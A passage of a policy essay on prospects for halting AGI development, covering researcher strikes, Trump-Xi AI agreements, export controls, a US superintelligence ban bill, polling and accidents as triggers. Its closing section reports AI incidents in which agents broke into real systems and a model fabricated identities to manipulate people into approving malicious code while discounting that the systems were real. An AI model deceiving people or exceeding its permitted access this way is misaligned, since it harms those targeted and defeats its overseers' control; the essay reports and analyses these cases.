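If half of the world's AI researchers refused to work and compute stayed the same, software progress would slow by about 32 per cent, according to a rough estimate from the formula Tadepalli uses. If nine in ten refused, it would slow by about 72 per cent. The formula treats all researchers as interchangeable, so it understates the slowdown if the people who left were the few who know how to run the largest training jobs.

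A refusal on that scale has never happened, and the signatures collected in July suggest it would be difficult to organise. When the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, 267 of the 1,134 were anonymous. Nearly a quarter were unwilling to be named on a request for government help, even though some of their own chief executives had signed it. Presumably far fewer would risk their jobs by joining a refusal.

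A smaller refusal would mostly change who does the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse, and other companies took over the work. AI companies could also replace researchers who refused, by hiring from rivals, universities or the world's tens of millions of software engineers. The replacements would be less skilled at first. They would also be less worried about AGI on average, because the most worried people would have left, and a company without those people might take more risks with what it built.

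A few resignations can still matter because outsiders learn from them what insiders think. An Anthropic researcher resigned and warned of the danger to humanity shortly before the chief executives spoke out in September. Losing one researcher can't have slowed Anthropic noticeably, but the warning made the subject hard to avoid.

AI threatens to take away what power the researchers have. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. After reading this, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all revised their predictions in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss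 all its human researchers than do without it.

By the same formula, a strike by every human researcher in the world would slow progress by only about 6 per cent if AI did nine-tenths of the research labour. If the forecast is right, researchers have about a year in which refusing to work could slow AGI substantially.

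## Are governments willing to agree to stop?

Neither the United States nor China has offered to stop developing AGI. In 2026 their presidents agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents, but Donald Trump kept opposing strong limits, and Xi Jinping asked only that AI stay under human control. Of the main proposals from other governments and politicians, only a bill in the US Congress would stop anyone from building superintelligence, and it has little chance of becoming law while Trump is president.

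### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the May meeting. Both described a stable relationship, but they meant different things by it. Washington emphasised practical deals, while Beijing emphasised a doctrine. Their accounts of what they agreed on AI later differed too.

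The clearest result came from the September meeting, where China and the United States set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of the eight. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the Chinese text and the White House's, which is almost the same but uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology.

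Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. American officials had announced plans for the channel before the two leaders met, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The summit itself therefore added little. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups because they could help keep disputes from escalating.

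After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought AI should have at least "minimum guardrails". He added that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described a more specific agreement. He said the two presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and no major military action by AI alone (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

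| Meeting | American account of what they agreed on AI | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | The same |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | Neither appears; Xi calls for coordination on safety |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, reports that Xi asked both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. It includes neither the guardrails nor the military agreement. China may still have agreed to both, but each side will find it harder to hold the other to a promise that only one has published. Both governments did announce the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

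Even if both sides confirmed the military agreement, it would restrict only how they use AI. A country could build a superintelligence without breaking the agreement, as long as an officer approved its major attacks.

### American reasons for and against stopping

Trump refuses to stop mainly because he wants America to stay ahead. Before the September summit he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails. In Shenzhen he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already set out this policy more than a year earlier, telling the UN Security Council in September 2025 that America rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

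He doesn't seem to oppose all rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in the same remarks he said some elements of AI are harmful and need careful management. A deal between two presidents might suit him better than a treaty run by a new international body, though a ban would still need inspectors of some kind.

His administration also doubts China's honesty. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios had accused Chinese groups before the May summit of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Officials who believe this will expect China to cheat on a ban too.

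The American economy has come to depend on AI investment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that computing equipment and software were 4 per cent of the economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. He guessed that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have let other industries make up about half of the difference. A ban that left existing models in service would do less economic damage than ending all AI spending, but it would still remove the main reason to build ever larger data centres. A president would get the blame for any recession that followed.

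The best reason for the United States to stop is that an out-of-control superintelligence would kill Americans along with everyone else. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) found that analysts accepted this in principle but disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe was. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC that the United States and China both wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for competing with each other. "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together," she said.

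### Chinese reasons for and against stopping

Xi talks about losing control of AI much more readily than Trump does. He called for AI to remain "always under human control" in Washington in September and repeated the idea in Shenzhen. The worry appears in Chinese policy documents too. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024, lists the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. China's leaders have their own reason to fear losing control of AI, since they have spent decades making sure that nothing in the country is beyond the Communist Party's control.

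But Xi has never said that keeping AI under control requires China to stop developing it. Any developer that believes it can control its AI can accept his principle and keep developing it. The principle would amount to a ban only if governments also agreed that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. American and Chinese experts could at least discuss that claim in the new dialogue, which would be more useful than discussing risks and benefits in general.

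China also wants AI for its economy. Its *AI Plus* plan of August 2025 sets a target of more than 90 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. This goal is less of an obstacle to a ban than America's wish to keep its lead in AI, because it is mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and offices, and China could pursue much of it with the models it already has.

Suspicion is probably a bigger obstacle. After the Beijing summit in May, an AI governance centre at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. But when American AI executives called for a slowdown in September, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media made the opposite accusation, calling the warnings "fearmongering" to help America. Within weeks both governments had softened their language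 enough to start a dialogue. Neither side loses anything by talking if the other turns out to be insincere, but it could lose a great deal by stopping.

### Export controls as diplomacy

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders holding hands and hugging despite this dispute and the resignation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

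Washington could help bring about a ban by offering to relax the restrictions if China promised to stop. But Bessent presented the restrictions as settled policy. He said that NVIDIA's H200 would remain the best chip China could buy under licence, and that China was ordering few of them because it wanted to build its own. If so, offering more H200s would do little to persuade China to stop. Washington would have to offer better chips, which it would be reluctant to do unless inspectors could track them.

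On 16 October, China proposed its own controls, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites and apps. The draft would exempt technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

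Neither country's controls limit what its own companies may build at home. Both do give officials practice at tracking who has which technology and where it is going, which a ban would require, though for now each government uses that knowledge against the other.

The two presidents may not discuss AI soon. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January. George Chen, a consultant, told Ng that the two sides might prefer to start with farm trade, which is easier than AI and chips and could build trust.

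### When both sides expect to win

Many people on each side seem to think time favours their own country, which makes a ban harder to agree on. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably "many years behind". Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was getting ahead. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July, and thought more American restrictions would only speed up China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

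A small extension of the earlier example shows why this matters. Suppose the winner of a race gains 10 and the loser loses 10. With probability r, whoever gets there first loses control, which costs each country 90. A country that thinks it has a probability p of winning expects a race to be worth

(1 − r)(20p − 10) − 90r,

compared with 0 if both stop. If both countries think the race is even, p is 0.5 and both prefer to stop at any risk above zero. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, both prefer to race unless r is above 4.3 per cent. At 80 per cent, the threshold is 6.3 per cent. They can't both be right, since their chances of winning add up to 140 or 160 per cent.

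Better information about who is ahead would therefore help if it showed that the race was close. If it showed that America really was far ahead, China would want to stop, but America would need some other reason to agree, such as greater fear of losing control.

### Other governments and Congress

| Initiative | What it would do | Would it stop anyone from building AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Manchester Compact | Set principles on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks | Not as proposed |
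| The Sanders-Casar bill in the US Congress | Outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | Yes, in the United States |
| China's draft export controls | Restrict exports of 23 AI technologies | No |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Limit weapons that act without human control | No |

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will promote the compact while it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes both the United States and China, but its declarations aren't binding. Burnham also wants international principles to come before a British AI law, according to *Britain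 prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), so Britain won't set an example by stopping first.

The compact could still help with a ban later. Inspectors would need incident disclosure and independent checks anyway, and "humans must always keep control" is close to what Xi has said. Trump's opposition to global rules is the obvious difficulty.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the magazine Reason attacked the list of traits. A broad list is hard to avoid if the aim is to stop well before AI becomes dangerous, but it gives every company that uses AI a reason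 to oppose the bill. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

The November elections improved the bill's chances, though probably not enough for it to become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely and that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well. But Trump could veto any bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. His term lasts until January 2029. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies slow down, so a ban signed by the next president might come too late.

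A ban in America alone might delay AGI by only six months or so, the time the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up. But it would bring an agreement closer than any of the other initiatives would, because it would bind most of the world's leading developers at once and let China see that America was prepared to stop.

The talks on autonomous weapons show how slow the United Nations can be. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to write them, and governments have not decided whether they will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare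 Command operating by October 2027, about a year before the experts are due to finish.

An AGI ban negotiated in the same kind of forum could easily take as long, which is another reason to let the United States and China negotiate first. But both are among the countries with the most to gain from autonomous weapons and AGI, so moving the talks out of a large forum would avoid the delay without resolving the disagreement.

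### What public opinion can predict

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from that September in which 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

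People who think AI is developing too fast might want a ban, a pause or only slower development. A 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute asked more directly about prohibition, and found that 64 per cent of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for such a prohibition. Support would probably fall once opponents had made their case, because people answering a poll don't have to weigh what they might lose.

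Popular support also predicts little unless people vote on it. Transformer judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes in 2026, except in some local races and ballot measures. The campaign in the early 1980s to freeze the nuclear arms race is a precedent. Polls found that around 70 per cent of Americans supported a freeze, about a million people marched for one in New York in 1982, and the House of Representatives endorsed it the next year. President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in 1984. But three years later he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to that.

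Public opinion elsewhere may not push governments in the same direction. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* surveyed 32 countries and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. China's government doesn't have to win elections, but it pays attention to public discontent and seems to face less of it over AI. If public pressure works at all, it will probably work on the US government first.

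### Would a frightening accident change their minds?

Some supporters of a ban hope that a serious accident will persuade governments where arguments have failed. Governments do sometimes reverse policy quickly after a disaster. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear power stations. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, and within days Merkel ordered the oldest German reactors to shut down. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

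The superpowers have reacted quickly too. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within ten months they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water.

In both cases, people had prepared the policy beforehand. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and had already passed one law to phase out nuclear power. The superpowers had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958. The responses were also limited. Most countries with nuclear power kept it after Fukushima, and the superpowers went on testing underground and building more weapons. The incident channel is comparable to the hotline set up in 1963, but Trump and Xi have yet to agree on anything like that year's test ban.

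An accident can also drive governments apart. Covid killed millions of people, and the United States and China blamed each other. Countries took until 2025 to adopt a pandemic treaty, and the United States stayed out. If an AI system of unknown origin shut down power grids in several countries, each government might suspect that a rival had attacked it before suspecting that developers had lost control of the system.

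The AI break-ins of 2026 were a small test of the argument. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal in June. An Anthropic model invented fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* recounts. Models from Meta and Google entered real companies' systems during tests. Governments responded with the incident channel, the dialogue and, in the United States, voluntary promises from companies about safety teams and auditors, but they did not halt the training of stronger models.

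The US government can act faster when it wants to. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). So officials can already keep a model off the market, but that doesn't stop a company from training the next one.

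The response was weak partly because each break-in had a reassuring explanation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The company still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but an official who wanted to believe AI was safe could blame the setup.

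Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how convincing an accident would have to be. Suppose a government puts the chance of losing control of AGI at 2 per cent, and would stop at 10 per cent. Its odds would have to rise from 2:98 to 10:90, a factor of about 5.4. A single accident would be enough if it were 5.4 times as likely in a world where people will lose control of AGI as in one where they won't. If a break-in were only 1.5 times as likely, the government would need to see five independent ones. A government that started at 0.1 per cent would need a factor of 111.

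Both governments would have to be convinced, and an accident or any other warning about AGI could also make them want AGI more. The bombing of Hiroshima led to the Baruch Plan, but it also made Stalin speed up his own bomb project. An AI that broke into a country's military networks might persuade its leaders that they needed a stronger AI.

Timing is also a problem. Weak AI systems cause accidents that people can recover from but also explain away. As the systems get stronger, their accidents become more persuasive but also more likely to be too big to recover from. Trump and Xi could rely less on luck by agreeing in advance which incidents would make both countries pause training. Their new channel would be the natural place to report such incidents, but so far they have announced neither a list nor a promise to pause.
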